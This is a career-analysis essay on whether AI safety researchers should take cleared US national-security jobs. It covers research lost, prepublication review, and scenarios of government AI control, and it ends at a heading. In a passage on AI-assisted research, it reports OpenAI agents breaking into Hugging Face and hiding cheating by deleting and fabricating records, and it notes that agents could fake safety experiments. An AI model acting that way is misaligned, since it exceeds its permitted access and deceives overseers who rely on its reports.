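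Collin Burns tried to move from AI companies into government. The Commerce Department chose Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of the Anthropic connection. The department told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, only that it had decided to go in another direction. Burns's replacement, Fall, was a politically safer choice but didn't stay long either.

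Three of these four people did very well, but that doesn't show how likely success is, because official biographies and newspaper profiles mostly cover successful careers. They usually leave out people like an analyst who left the NSA after five years, found that nonprofits wanted publications, and took a job in corporate compliance.

### Where fellowship alumni went

Fellowship figures are slightly better evidence because they cover whole groups. The Horizon Fellowship places experts in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks for up to two years. Over 90% of its alumni moved to full-time policy or government jobs, according to the program's own text, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). According to a Horizon job advertisement, the program has placed more than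 80 fellows since 2022, with another 35 in 2026.

TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices. Of the 130 fellows it had placed by December 2025, 35 (27%) became full-time congressional staff (TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025)). In a separate post, TechCongress reports that two-thirds of its alumni are in the public sector and "social impact" work. Horizon's 90% is higher than TechCongress's 27% at least partly because Horizon counts any policy job, while TechCongress counts only jobs in Congress.

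Both programs select people who already want this work, and both have reasons to report good results. Neither compares its fellows with applicants it narrowly rejected, many of whom may have found policy jobs anyway. The figures also combine cleared and uncleared jobs, so they can't show whether a clearance helped anyone.

Horizon fellows gain a reputation as well as experience. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* treats Horizon's links to the effective altruism movement as suspicious. But it also counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That spread should help at least some of the network survive any election.

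### Would another job have built the same capital faster?

A frontier developer is almost certainly a better place than government to build technical skill, because its staff work with unreleased models every day, while the government's testers depend on what companies agree to share. A think tank is a faster way to build a public reputation, because its researchers publish under their own names. Staff with security clearances build their reputations mainly among colleagues, and some must submit their writing for review for the rest of their lives.

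Even a security clearance doesn't require a government job. OpenAI's advertisement for a personnel security specialist describes a steady flow of employees who need clearances for classified projects. A researcher could do technical work there and get a clearance if a project required one.

The clearest advantage of government service is knowledge of how agencies work, but a fellowship can teach much of it in a year. The Horizon fellowship pays $130,000 to fellows with at least three years' experience or a doctorate, requires no policy background, and has placed people at the Commerce and State Departments and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But a year at Commerce wouldn't teach anyone how the NSA works. Working in an intelligence agency is the only good way to learn that or to satisfy the few employers who insist on intelligence experience.

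Three years there would meet Apollo's minimum for intelligence experience. Further years add seniority and deeper trust, which are very valuable to people who stay but much less so to people who plan to leave. Those who plan to leave are better off lining up the next job before they resign, because an employer with classified contracts can keep their clearance active. Most nonprofits can't, so the two-year window for reinstating it starts on the last day of cleared work.

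## How much safety research is lost?

A safety researcher who takes a cleared job usually gives up most of their research. The field as a whole loses less than that, because someone else can take over the old job and the new one may leave room for some research. As a rough formula:

research lost = research the person would have done − research the replacement does instead − research the cleared job allows

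Suppose someone who would have produced one unit of useful research a year at a nonprofit leaves for a cleared job, where they can produce only 0.1 units. The nonprofit hires the runner-up, who produces 0.7 units. The field then loses 0.2 units a year.

If the runner-up left another safety group to take the job, that group now has a vacancy. Each hire from within the field opens another vacancy until someone joins from outside, so overall the field loses the person who left and gains a newcomer.

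If a junior safety researcher leaves for the NSA, someone about as good will probably replace them within months. Most people enter technical safety research through fellowships, which will train an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

Senior researchers are much harder to replace. Employers struggle to find people who can set their own direction and supervise others, and this shortage limits how many juniors they can take on. When a research lead leaves, the juniors on the team may get less done, so the field can lose more than the lead's own output.

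### How many researchers are there?

The latest public count of AI safety staff, from September 2025, lists about 620 full-time technical staff at 68 organizations and about 490 people at 45 policy, governance and advocacy organizations. The headcounts are estimates based on the websites of organizations found through Google and an AI research tool. Technical staff numbers had been growing by about 21% a year, which would bring them to roughly 790 by December 2026.

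| Researchers who leave | Share of 620 technical staff (2025) | Share of 790 technical staff (projected, late 2026) | Share of all 1,110 staff (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.13% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 6.3% | 4.5% |

Fifty would be a very large number of departures, more than the Horizon Fellowship's whole 2026 class.

These shares are probably too high, because the count misses a lot of people. It lists ten technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who works there put the number at about 18. It omits many Chinese groups, and its figures of 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind look low. It also overcounts in places, listing 25 people at one Cambridge center when perhaps a quarter of them work on advanced AI.

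Conference papers also suggest a bigger field. An AI classifier read the titles and abstracts of nearly 56,000 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. It labeled nine papers from 2019 as safety research and 999 from 2026, though one of the three 2026 conferences had not yet taken place. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a known safety organization or funder behind them. Many of the other authors presumably work at universities and spend only part of their time on safety, so the number of papers doesn't show how many researchers there are. But if the field has closer to 2,000 full-time researchers, fifty departures would be 2.5% of it.

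### Why the average misleads

Dividing by the size of the field treats every researcher as equally productive. Suppose instead that the best tenth of the 620 technical staff produce half of the valuable work. Each of those 62 people then accounts for about 0.8% of it, and each of the other 558 for about 0.09%. Ten departures could remove anywhere from less than 1% to about 8% of that work, depending on who leaves. The one-half share is only an assumption, but any strong skew gives a similar result.

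The same ten people also matter more in a small specialty. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference data, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only 55 test for dangerous capabilities, and nine are about control, which means getting useful work from a model that may be untrustworthy. Conference data undercounts work in newer areas, where people often publish on blogs or as preprints, but the differences are still large.

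Compute verification, which means checking how someone is using AI chips, is a smaller field still. Tom Milton, who runs a British hardware lab, told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on it. If ten left, the field would lose a fifth of its engineers. Intelligence agencies also have good reason to care about compute verification, because the United States could not rely on an AI agreement with China without some way to check compliance.

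Agencies want people who can test models and secure networks, and they can clear only US citizens. The field would therefore lose people mostly from American evaluation and security teams, and hardly any from, say, a theory group in Europe.

### Older tools and secret results

Whether a cleared researcher has worse tools than before depends on where they used to work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders do. That figure is rough, but the gap is real, and a researcher who leaves a frontier developer for an agency loses access to both that computing power and the company's unreleased models.

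A researcher who leaves a university for a national security job might gain access to models that the public can't use. The NSA, for example, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model while the company was still withholding it from the public. But Anthropic's disputes with the government showed that this access is fragile. A study that depends on one company's model could end halfway through because of a dispute between a Cabinet secretary and the company's chief executive.

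Some research, such as an experiment that changes how a frontier model is trained, can only happen at a developer. But plenty of other work is cheap. An agency could easily afford the roughly $18,000 that Anthropic spent on computing for one recent safety project. Getting permission to run AI agents for hundreds of hours on a secure network may be harder than finding the money.

A classified result can still improve a government test or stop a bad purchase. But much of a good paper's value comes from the work other people build on it, and few people can read a classified paper. Researchers without access can't build on the result, and some may spend a year rediscovering it.

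Private research can be secret too, which makes the comparison less lopsided. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, got unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers. A researcher who turns down the NSA for a frontier developer may therefore publish less than they hope, although the developer can still use their unpublished findings in its models.

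Government secrecy may also spread to private research. Constantin reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their AI work on cryptography while the NSA considers its rules. The summary of VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If similar rules applied to safety research, staying at a company would no longer guarantee that a researcher could share results. So far the NSA's rules concern encryption, a small part of what safety researchers do.

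### Skills that age

A researcher who returns after a few years of cleared work will find the tools have changed. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Two years later, its successor could complete 12-hour tasks. Someone away for those two years would have missed almost the whole change from writing code by hand to directing agents that write it.

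Research topics also change. Between 2020 and 2022, the largest area in the conference data was adversarial robustness, which aims to make models resist inputs designed to fool them. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, and work on scheming and on monitoring models grew from almost nothing. A method can also stop working. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours expects researchers will soon be unable to catch misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning unless companies make a big effort to preserve that ability.

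The loss includes the time a researcher needs to catch up after leaving government. If a researcher takes a three-year cleared job and then needs six months to become productive again, the field loses three and a half years of their research, minus whatever their replacement did. People who tested current models at the agency will need less time to catch up than people who wrote policy memos.

Security specialists, whose skills go out of date more slowly, risk the least. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, picking up the AI background is much easier than learning security quickly, so a specialist who does security work for the government is practicing the part of the job that is harder to learn.

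### Many recruits would never have been researchers

Almost no safety research is lost when the person taking the job wasn't going to do research. In its review of national security careers, 80,000 Hours says many of the roles need less technical skill than people expect, and that social skills, clear writing and the ability to brief busy people often matter more. When a lawyer or former congressional aide takes such a job, the field loses no experiments, though it may lose some policy work. Several hundred people a year finish fellowships in AI governance, so someone else can often do that work.

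Other jobs do compete with research groups for the same people. In August 2026, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed a post for a computer scientist at Fort Belvoir, an Army base in Virginia, at $121,785 to $158,322 a year. The computer scientist would design tests of AI systems for national security and assess the systems' robustness, bias and security. A good candidate could probably also work at METR or Apollo Research. At Fort Belvoir they would still be testing AI, but to find out whether particular systems work rather than to develop better ways to test any system.

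The June memorandum's push for research on controllability could add jobs that involve real research. Some of the work is public even at a nuclear weapons laboratory, such as the 2025 Los Alamos paper on national security and powerful AI.

### The British comparison

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that government work can be compatible with open research. The 2025 count lists 50 technical staff there, more than at any other organization on the list, including Anthropic, and another 25 staff in governance. The technical staff alone match the number in the last row of the table above, and they already work for a government.

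The field did not lose their research as it would lose the research of fifty people who joined the NSA. The institute publishes technical papers and lets anyone use Inspect, its software for testing models. The public can also read about its warnings to policymakers. In December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news feed, it warned them that methods for monitoring AI models were advancing too slowly compared with the models.

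Working for a government need not mean giving up much safety research. Research is lost when work is classified or staff lack time for it, and both problems vary by employer. CAISI, the closest American equivalent to the British institute, has only a fraction of its budget, so an American who wants to do public research inside government has far fewer places to apply.

Someone who wants to use secret intelligence to protect AI companies from theft will still have to accept more secrecy than the British institute requires.

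### Does AI make an extra researcher less valuable?

These calculations assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

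The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data includes other labs' models. It also measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which is different from how fast researchers are making them safe.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a more direct test on safety research, in which AI agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined agent time, proposing their own hypotheses, running the tests and sharing findings with one another.

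This is a good argument that an extra researcher is worth less than before. The computing for that project cost $18,000, less than two months' pay for the Fort Belvoir tester. If a safety group can buy this much experimental work so cheaply, it can partly replace a departing junior researcher with software. The field then loses mostly the person's judgment, which a junior may not have much of yet.

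The same experiment also supports the opposite conclusion. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale production models. Anthropic says that choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends are still human strengths. Someone who is good at these can now direct far more work than they could do alone. If they leave, that work is lost unless another researcher has time to take it on.

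Surveys and productivity models give some idea of the size of this effect. METR (2026) asked technical staff how much AI had raised the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output there. This estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

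If AI doubled everyone's research output, the shares in the table would not change, because each person who leaves would take twice as much research out of a total twice as large. The loss grows if AI helps researchers less in government than at developers. Suppose it doubles a researcher's output at a frontier developer but adds only a fifth on a classified network with older models. Of two people who would once have done equally good research in either place, the one at the developer would then produce two-thirds more than the one in government, and a move to government would lose more research than it did in 2023.

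Human researchers may also matter more because AI agents' work needs checking. Earlier in 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. 80,000 Hours reports that the agents worked hard to hide their cheating and tried to delete and fabricate records. An agent doing safety research could fake an experiment in the same way, and a false finding that a model is safe might be worse than no finding. Reviewers are already at risk of falling behind. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what the models write.

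This advantage may not last. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice was poor, so the test doesn't show that the models have better judgment overall, but they are improving. If they catch up within a few years, the research that people direct before then is the most valuable, so more is lost when a researcher leaves early.

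For now, the second argument looks stronger for senior people and the first for juniors. A researcher whose main skill is running experiments that others design gives up less safety research by taking a cleared job than they would have two years ago. Researchers who can spot a fabricated result give up more than before, and unfortunately for the field, they are also the people a government testing team needs most.

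## How far does cleared work limit what a person can say in public?

People who have worked at the NSA can criticize the government's AI policy in public, but for the rest of their lives they must let the agency review much of what they write about it before it is published. Reviewers are supposed to remove only secrets and leave opinions alone. For someone who wants to influence fast-moving AI debates, the wait may be a bigger problem than the deletions.

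### What ends on the last day of the job

| Restriction | Who has to follow it | What it limits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure agreement (Standard Form 312) | Everyone with access to classified information | Giving that information to anyone without authorization | Never |
| Prepublication review | Current and former staff and contractors, under rules that vary by agency | Publishing work-related material before the agency approves it | Never |
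| Employer's approval | Current staff who speak for the agency | Official articles, talks and interviews | On leaving |
| Hatch Act | Federal civilian employees, with stricter limits at intelligence agencies | Partisan political activity | On leaving |

People with clearances sign Standard Form 312, which prohibits them from disclosing classified information but doesn't restrict their opinions. Those who need access to compartmented intelligence also sign Form 4414, in which they promise to submit for review any writing, even fiction, that contains such intelligence or seems to derive from it. Agencies add their own rules, and according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review*, every intelligence agency imposes lifelong review on at least some former employees. A CAISI tester with only a Secret clearance may therefore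 have much less to submit than an NSA tester who does similar work.

The NSA's *Prepublication Review* web page counts contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients as "affiliates" with the same lifetime obligations as the agency's employees. An engineer at an AI company could take on these obligations through one NSA contract without ever working for the government.

Current employees face further limits. Anyone who speaks for the NSA needs a manager's approval, and the public affairs office then checks the text against the agency's messaging standards. The agency's policy on public releases (NSA, 2021) lets staff write in a private capacity without a manager's approval, as long as the text passes prepublication review. They may also need a disclaimer if they mention the agency. As written, the policy allows a current employee to publish criticism of the NSA's own testing rules.

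Speaking publicly while doing cleared work would take some courage in practice. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and clearance revocations are teaching intelligence staff that only silence keeps their jobs safe. Curlee's examples in *The Censorship Machine* (2026) include 160 people on loan to the National Security Council whom the White House sidelined in its first week, and at least 20 Justice Department staff fired for having worked for Special Counsel Jack Smith. These examples involve past assignments and suspected loyalties, not published articles, but they still give an employee good reason to fear retaliation for publishing something the administration dislikes.

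The Hatch Act, a 1939 law, generally bars federal civilian employees from running in partisan elections, asking for political donations or campaigning at work. Most can volunteer for a campaign in their free time, but staff at the NSA, the CIA and several other security agencies can't. They may vote, give money and say which candidate they prefer, but they may not knock on doors for a candidate or share a campaign's posts online.

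A CAISI tester could spend weekends campaigning for a candidate who wants mandatory AI testing, while an NSA tester could not. Both could argue for mandatory testing, as long as they didn't do it on behalf of a party or candidate. These limits end with the job. A former NSA tester can run for Congress, although the agency would have to review any campaign biography that described their work there.

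### Snepp and Edgar

The leading case on prepublication review is about Frank Snepp, who promised when he joined the CIA in 1968 not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He later published *Decent Interval*, about CIA activities in South Vietnam, without submitting the manuscript for review. The government conceded for the purposes of the lawsuit that the book revealed nothing classified.

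In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court majority held that Snepp had broken a duty of trust by publishing his book without review, and that the government could take all his profits from it. He had already received about $60,000 in advances. A lower court's order that he submit his future writing for review also stayed in force.

Three justices dissented. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the contract existed to protect confidential information, and that Snepp's book had revealed none. The majority relied on testimony from the CIA's director that some sources had stopped working with the agency because of the book "and others like it", so it is hard to tell how much of that damage Snepp caused.

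In 2019, five former national security employees challenged the whole prepublication review system, arguing that its rules were vague, gave reviewers too much discretion and set no binding deadlines. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them in June 2021 in *Edgar v. Haines* (Niemeyer, 2021). The court accepted that the rules could plausibly deter an ordinary person from speaking, which was enough to let the plaintiffs sue. But it found the rules a reasonable way to protect secrets, and held that the plaintiffs had largely waived their objections by signing the agreements.

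Judge Niemeyer compared the review process to a funnel, with agencies collecting a broad range of writing and removing only the small part that is sensitive. This describes the rules fairly, but it leaves out the articles people never write because they want to avoid review. One plaintiff, Mark Fallon, said he had turned down offers to write op-eds because of possible delays and unjustified objections.

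The Supreme Court declined to hear *Edgar v. Haines*, a challenge to the government's prepublication review system, on May 23, 2022, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The lower court's ruling was about the rules in general, so authors can still sue over a particular act of censorship, according to Federal News Network. An article in Just Security, a law and policy forum, says there is a strong argument that the system violates the First Amendment.

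The main change since then is Intelligence Community Directive 711, a common directive for the intelligence agencies, but the duty to submit material for review remains. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) applies the directive and promises to acknowledge submissions within five business days, according to DIA's *PrePublication Review*.

### How long the review takes

| Agency | Official target | Reported times |
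|---|---|---|
| NSA | 25 working days in its policy, up to 30 on its website | 30 to 90 days or more |
| CIA | 30 days as a general rule | Usually under two months for one author's books, but 11 months for the latest |
| Pentagon | Authors should submit articles at least 10 working days ahead, and books at least 30 | About seven months for one book |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 30 calendar days | About three months for one book and six for another |

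The review times reported for the NSA come from the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association's *Pre-Publication Review*, which advises contributors to the group's magazine. The other times come from the plaintiffs in *Edgar v. Haines*. The court did not rule on whether those reviews took too long.

All the plaintiffs' figures are for books, and at least two of those books also had to go to a second agency. A short article should be quicker. The CIA promises to handle short, urgent pieces as fast as practicable, but no agency seems to publish how long such reviews take.

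Authors can win back much of what reviewers remove if they have time to appeal. Richard Immerman, a historian who had worked for the intelligence director's office, eventually published roughly 80% of the material that agencies had first cut from his book. Timothy Edgar, another plaintiff, accepted his cuts because he didn't want to delay his book or spoil his relationship with the reviewers. A lawyer told Federal News Network that reviewers cut too much because they have good reason to and no reason not to.

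### A former NSA evaluator writes an article

Suppose someone who spent three years testing AI models at the NSA now works at a nonprofit. They want to publish a 1,500-word article arguing that the agency's classified benchmark should cover biological risks as well as hacking, and that 30 days is too little time to test a model before its release.

NSA policy exempts information that is not about the NSA, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, was not obtained through the NSA, and is not related to the author's work there. It isn't entirely clear whether a text must meet all three conditions, but a careful author would assume so, because the examples of exempt subjects on the agency's website include gardening, cooking and sports. For an AI specialist, the rules work out roughly like this:

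- They can freely publish an opinion on a bill about chatbots for children, if they rely on news reports and never worked on anything similar.
- Criticism of CAISI's tests, or of a company's published results, is a gray area because the author did related work. It would be safer to submit it.
- They must submit the planned article, even if every fact in it comes from the public executive order. It should pass, since the order's limits on testing are no secret.
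- They can't publish the benchmark's tasks, a classified threshold or the secret test results of a particular model, however useful these would be to the argument.

Even if a reporter has already revealed the threshold, a former employee can't simply repeat it, because doing so might confirm the report. When reviewers decide whether to allow such material, they may consider how much authority the author has from working at the NSA, so that experience can make an article harder to clear.

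The author must submit the full, final text, on paper if they no longer have access to a classified network. After approval, they can correct grammar or cut a paragraph, but they must resubmit the article if they add new information or context. This makes normal editing difficult, because an editor may ask for two sentences about yesterday's news.

Suppose the author submits the article on Monday, January 4, 2027, hoping to influence the Super Intelligence Force, whose recommendations are due around the start of February. If the NSA takes its full 25 business days, the answer will come on February 9. If the deadline passes without an answer, the author still can't publish, because the agency doesn't treat silence as approval. If the reviewers cut something important and the author appeals the next day, the NSA has another 30 business days, until late March, to decide.

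Prepublication review can take too long for a person to join a fast-moving public debate. The government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model for 18 days in June 2026. A former evaluator who submitted a comment for review on the first day could have waited until July 21 for a decision, three weeks after the restriction ended.

Delay does much less damage to an argument that will still matter next year, such as the case for testing biological risks. An author can write such pieces in advance, get them approved and publish them when the subject is in the news. Live interviews are harder to plan for, because the author can submit a prepared speech but not answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Even private help to other writers can fall under the rules. If a journalist asks the evaluator to check an unpublished article about the NSA, the agency treats the evaluator's comments as a publication.

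### Would a company or a university allow more?

Someone who turns down the NSA for an AI company may face broader limits on criticism. In November 2026, the Washington Post reported that many staff at Google DeepMind in London had signed agreements not to disparage the company. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of that report, describes a group in which dozens of employees discussed the clause. One employee told the Post that the public has a right to know about the technology's harms.

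The ban is for life, but Google says it doesn't apply the ban to former employees and has already changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Researchers want Google to change the old contracts too. It is unclear whether Google could enforce the ban.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in May 2024, when reporters revealed that departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

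A clause like DeepMind's covers opinions as well as information. A former NSA evaluator can publish, after review, that the agency's tests are worthless, while a DeepMind researcher who wrote the same about Google's tests could break the agreement even if every fact were already public. But courts are much more likely to enforce the government's rules, and people who reveal classified information can go to prison.

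Some company staff speak out anyway. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a former employee criticizes Google's contracts with the Department of Homeland Security. The writer says little about private conversations and admits that this meant leaving out material that supported the argument. Current staff are more cautious. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) about an open letter against military uses of Google's technology, but would speak only anonymously. Another person told the magazine that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage.

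Academics and nonprofit staff are usually much freer to speak publicly. Most can respond to a news story the same afternoon without having their article checked for secrets. They are limited mainly by how much they know. When they get inside access, they may have to accept restrictions too, as METR did at Anthropic.

People who want to write about AI every week would give up a lot by joining the NSA, and would probably do better at a university or nonprofit. People choosing between the NSA and a frontier developer give up less, because the company may restrict them too. Those who rarely publish would still have to submit their résumés for review, but would otherwise notice little difference.

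### What a cleared person can say in private

Cleared staff can speak in meetings that public critics can't attend. During the encryption talks of 2026, officials could argue for or against a pause for months before the public knew about it. A cleared specialist can also give a congressional intelligence committee a model's actual test results, which an outside expert would have to guess at. But such a briefing can't build public pressure, and if the committee ignores it, hardly anyone will find out.

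Former insiders also get more attention. Niemeyer observed that the public tends to hear them as speaking with authority, which is often why former officials join public debates at all. A six-week review may be worth the wait if the author's NSA experience persuades senators who would have ignored the same argument from an academic.

Intelligence staff and contractors also have a legal way to report wrongdoing that involves classified information. Under a 1998 law, they can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Later rules forbid managers to retaliate, including by revoking the person's clearance.

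This channel covers serious problems in intelligence activities, such as broken laws, but not differences of opinion about public policy. The evaluator would have a strong complaint if NSA officials falsified a model's test results, but probably not if they honestly set the danger threshold too high. Reckless behavior by a private AI company would also be hard to report through this channel unless an intelligence agency was involved. A company employee might have a better channel for reporting that behavior, because California passed a law in 2025 that protects some safety staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic risks.

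Even a complaint that qualifies can be delayed. In 2019, an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent. On the Justice Department's advice, the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress until about three weeks after the deadline. Trump fired the inspector general the following year.

Protection against retaliation is also limited. An NSA evaluator who loses their clearance also loses their job. Anyone who loses a clearance after complaining can appeal within the executive branch, but judges have generally refused to second-guess the government on who should hold one since the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988.

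## Does the career pay off in several futures or only one?

Someone who takes a cleared job mainly to be in place for a government takeover of AI development is relying on one future, which looks fairly unlikely on the evidence so far. Some other cleared jobs would be worth doing whoever builds the most capable AI. A short calculation shows how likely a takeover must be to justify waiting for one.

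### The break-even probability

Let p be the chance that a government AGI project begins by the end of 2030. If a project comes, the cleared career does more good than the person's best alternative, by an amount G. If none comes, it does less good, by an amount L. The expected advantage of the cleared career is then

pG − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when pG is greater than L − pL, or in other words when

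p > L / (L + G)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which depends only on the ratio of G to L. Someone who puts p at 20% should take the cleared job if G is more than four times L. At 3%, G has to be more than 32 times L. The public evidence is consistent with either figure for p, so two well-informed people with the same job offers could reasonably choose differently.

If L is zero or negative, the cleared job is at least as good as the alternative even if no project comes. If G is also positive, the cleared job is the better choice at any p above zero. The person then doesn't need to estimate how likely a takeover is, because p affects only how much better the job is.

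A forced merger might bring a leading safety researcher at a frontier developer into a government project along with the company's models, and the researcher might have more influence there than an official who had waited years for the project. In that case, G is negative for the researcher. If the cleared job is also worse for them without a project, it is the worse choice at every value of p.

### An invented example

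Suppose an insider does 10 points of useful work if a government project is built, and an outsider does 3. If no project is built, the insider does 4 and the outsider 5. Being an insider therefore gains 7 points with a project (G) and loses 1 without one (L), so the break-even probability of a project is 1/8, or 12.5%.

That assumes every insider ends up somewhere useful. If only one in five does, and the other four achieve no more than outsiders, the average insider scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 if a project is built, and G drops to 1.4. The table also covers the case where the insider's job is nearly worthless without a project.

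| Assumption | Insider's score with a project | Insider's score without one | G | L | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every insider lands where it matters | 10 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 12.5% |
| One in five does | 4.4 | 4 | 1.4 | 1 | 42% |
| One in five does, and the job achieves little without a project | 4.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 4 | 74% |

One in five doesn't seem too pessimistic an estimate of the share of insiders who would be in the right agency, though nobody has measured it. The Treasury's sudden importance in 2026 surprised most observers, and the next surprise could involve a different agency. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, expects AI to transform biology as well as hacking. According to Horizon Launchpad, that would probably give a larger role to offices that have handled biological incidents. Someone who had spent eight years at the NSA might then be in the wrong agency.

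Halving L, the loss from taking the cleared job if no project is built, lowers the break-even probability exactly as much as doubling G, the gain if one is built. L is much easier for an applicant to change. They can ask people in an office what they changed last year and turn down the job if the answer is vague, but they can't check in advance how much influence they would have in a project that doesn't exist. If the applicant finds a cleared job that would achieve 5.5 points without a project, L is −0.5 and the likelihood of a takeover no longer affects the choice.

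The scores have to be counterfactual, so they should exclude whatever the next candidate would have done, and they should include harm. An insider who endorses weak tests could score −2 if no project is built. With the one-in-five figure, that would raise the break-even probability to 83%.

### Five futures instead of two

"No government project" covers several very different worlds, and a job can do well in one and badly in another. Five futures are more useful:

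- Light oversight: the government buys and uses AI but leaves its development to companies.
- Staged state control: officials go on much as they did in 2026, or further.
- A state project: either a state laboratory or a forced merger.
- An international slowdown: the United States and China agree to pause or limit the training of the most capable models.
- A hostile government: officials see safety work as an obstacle and push out people who do it.

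The ratings below are rough judgments about how much a competent person could achieve.

| Role | Light oversight | Staged state control | State project | International slowdown | Hostile government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared: helping to prevent model theft | Good | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| Cleared: testing models at the NSA | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Cleared: policy work at headquarters | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
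| Cleared: intelligence on foreign AI | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Safety research at a frontier developer | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Engineering ways to verify an AI agreement | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Public research, investigation or campaigning | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good |

Preventing model theft is a good career choice in almost every future, because someone has to guard the models whoever owns them. A state project would inherit the companies' weak security. If countries agreed to slow down AI development, a stolen model could help one of them get around the agreement. Even officials who dislike safety researchers don't want China to have American model weights. Policy work at headquarters is a good choice only if there is a state project.

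In an international slowdown, early work on verification would be more valuable than an early clearance. Tom Milton of the British hardware lab told 80,000 Hours that if the two governments struck a deal next month, the only option would be to shut down data centers entirely. The lab's pilot system repeats a cluster's work on a separate server and checks that the agreed model accounts for all the network traffic. Custom verification hardware takes a long time to design and test, and both sides have to trust it, so people who start after a deal would be too late to help with the first version.

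Cleared staff would still be useful in a slowdown, because intelligence agencies could look for undeclared data centers. But that future may be remote. Julian Gewirtz, who was responsible for China at the National Security Council under Biden, told 80,000 Hours that designing an ideal agreement in the abstract is unproductive. He would start with steps that each country takes in its own interest.

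With five futures, the expected advantage of a job is the sum of each future's probability multiplied by the job's advantage in it. Suppose the chances are 25% for light oversight, 45% for staged control and 10% for each of the others. Suppose also that a policy job someone accepts to wait for a takeover is 7 points better than the alternative in a state project and equal to it in a slowdown, but 3 points worse under light oversight, 1 point worse under staged control and 4 points worse under a hostile government. On average, the policy job is 0.9 points worse than the alternative. Its advantage in a state project would have to be 16 points for the two jobs to be equal on average.

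A job in company security might score 2 points higher than the alternative if there is a state project, 1 point higher under staged control or a slowdown, and 1 point lower in each of the other two futures. Averaged across all five, it would score 0.4 points higher. Its advantage is never large, but it does well in the most likely future.

The futures also overlap. In 2026 the government expanded its control over AI companies in stages while trying to drive one of them, Anthropic, out of federal work. Someone judging whether this career would be worthwhile has to decide which part of such a mix would matter most for their job.

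### One person and a whole field

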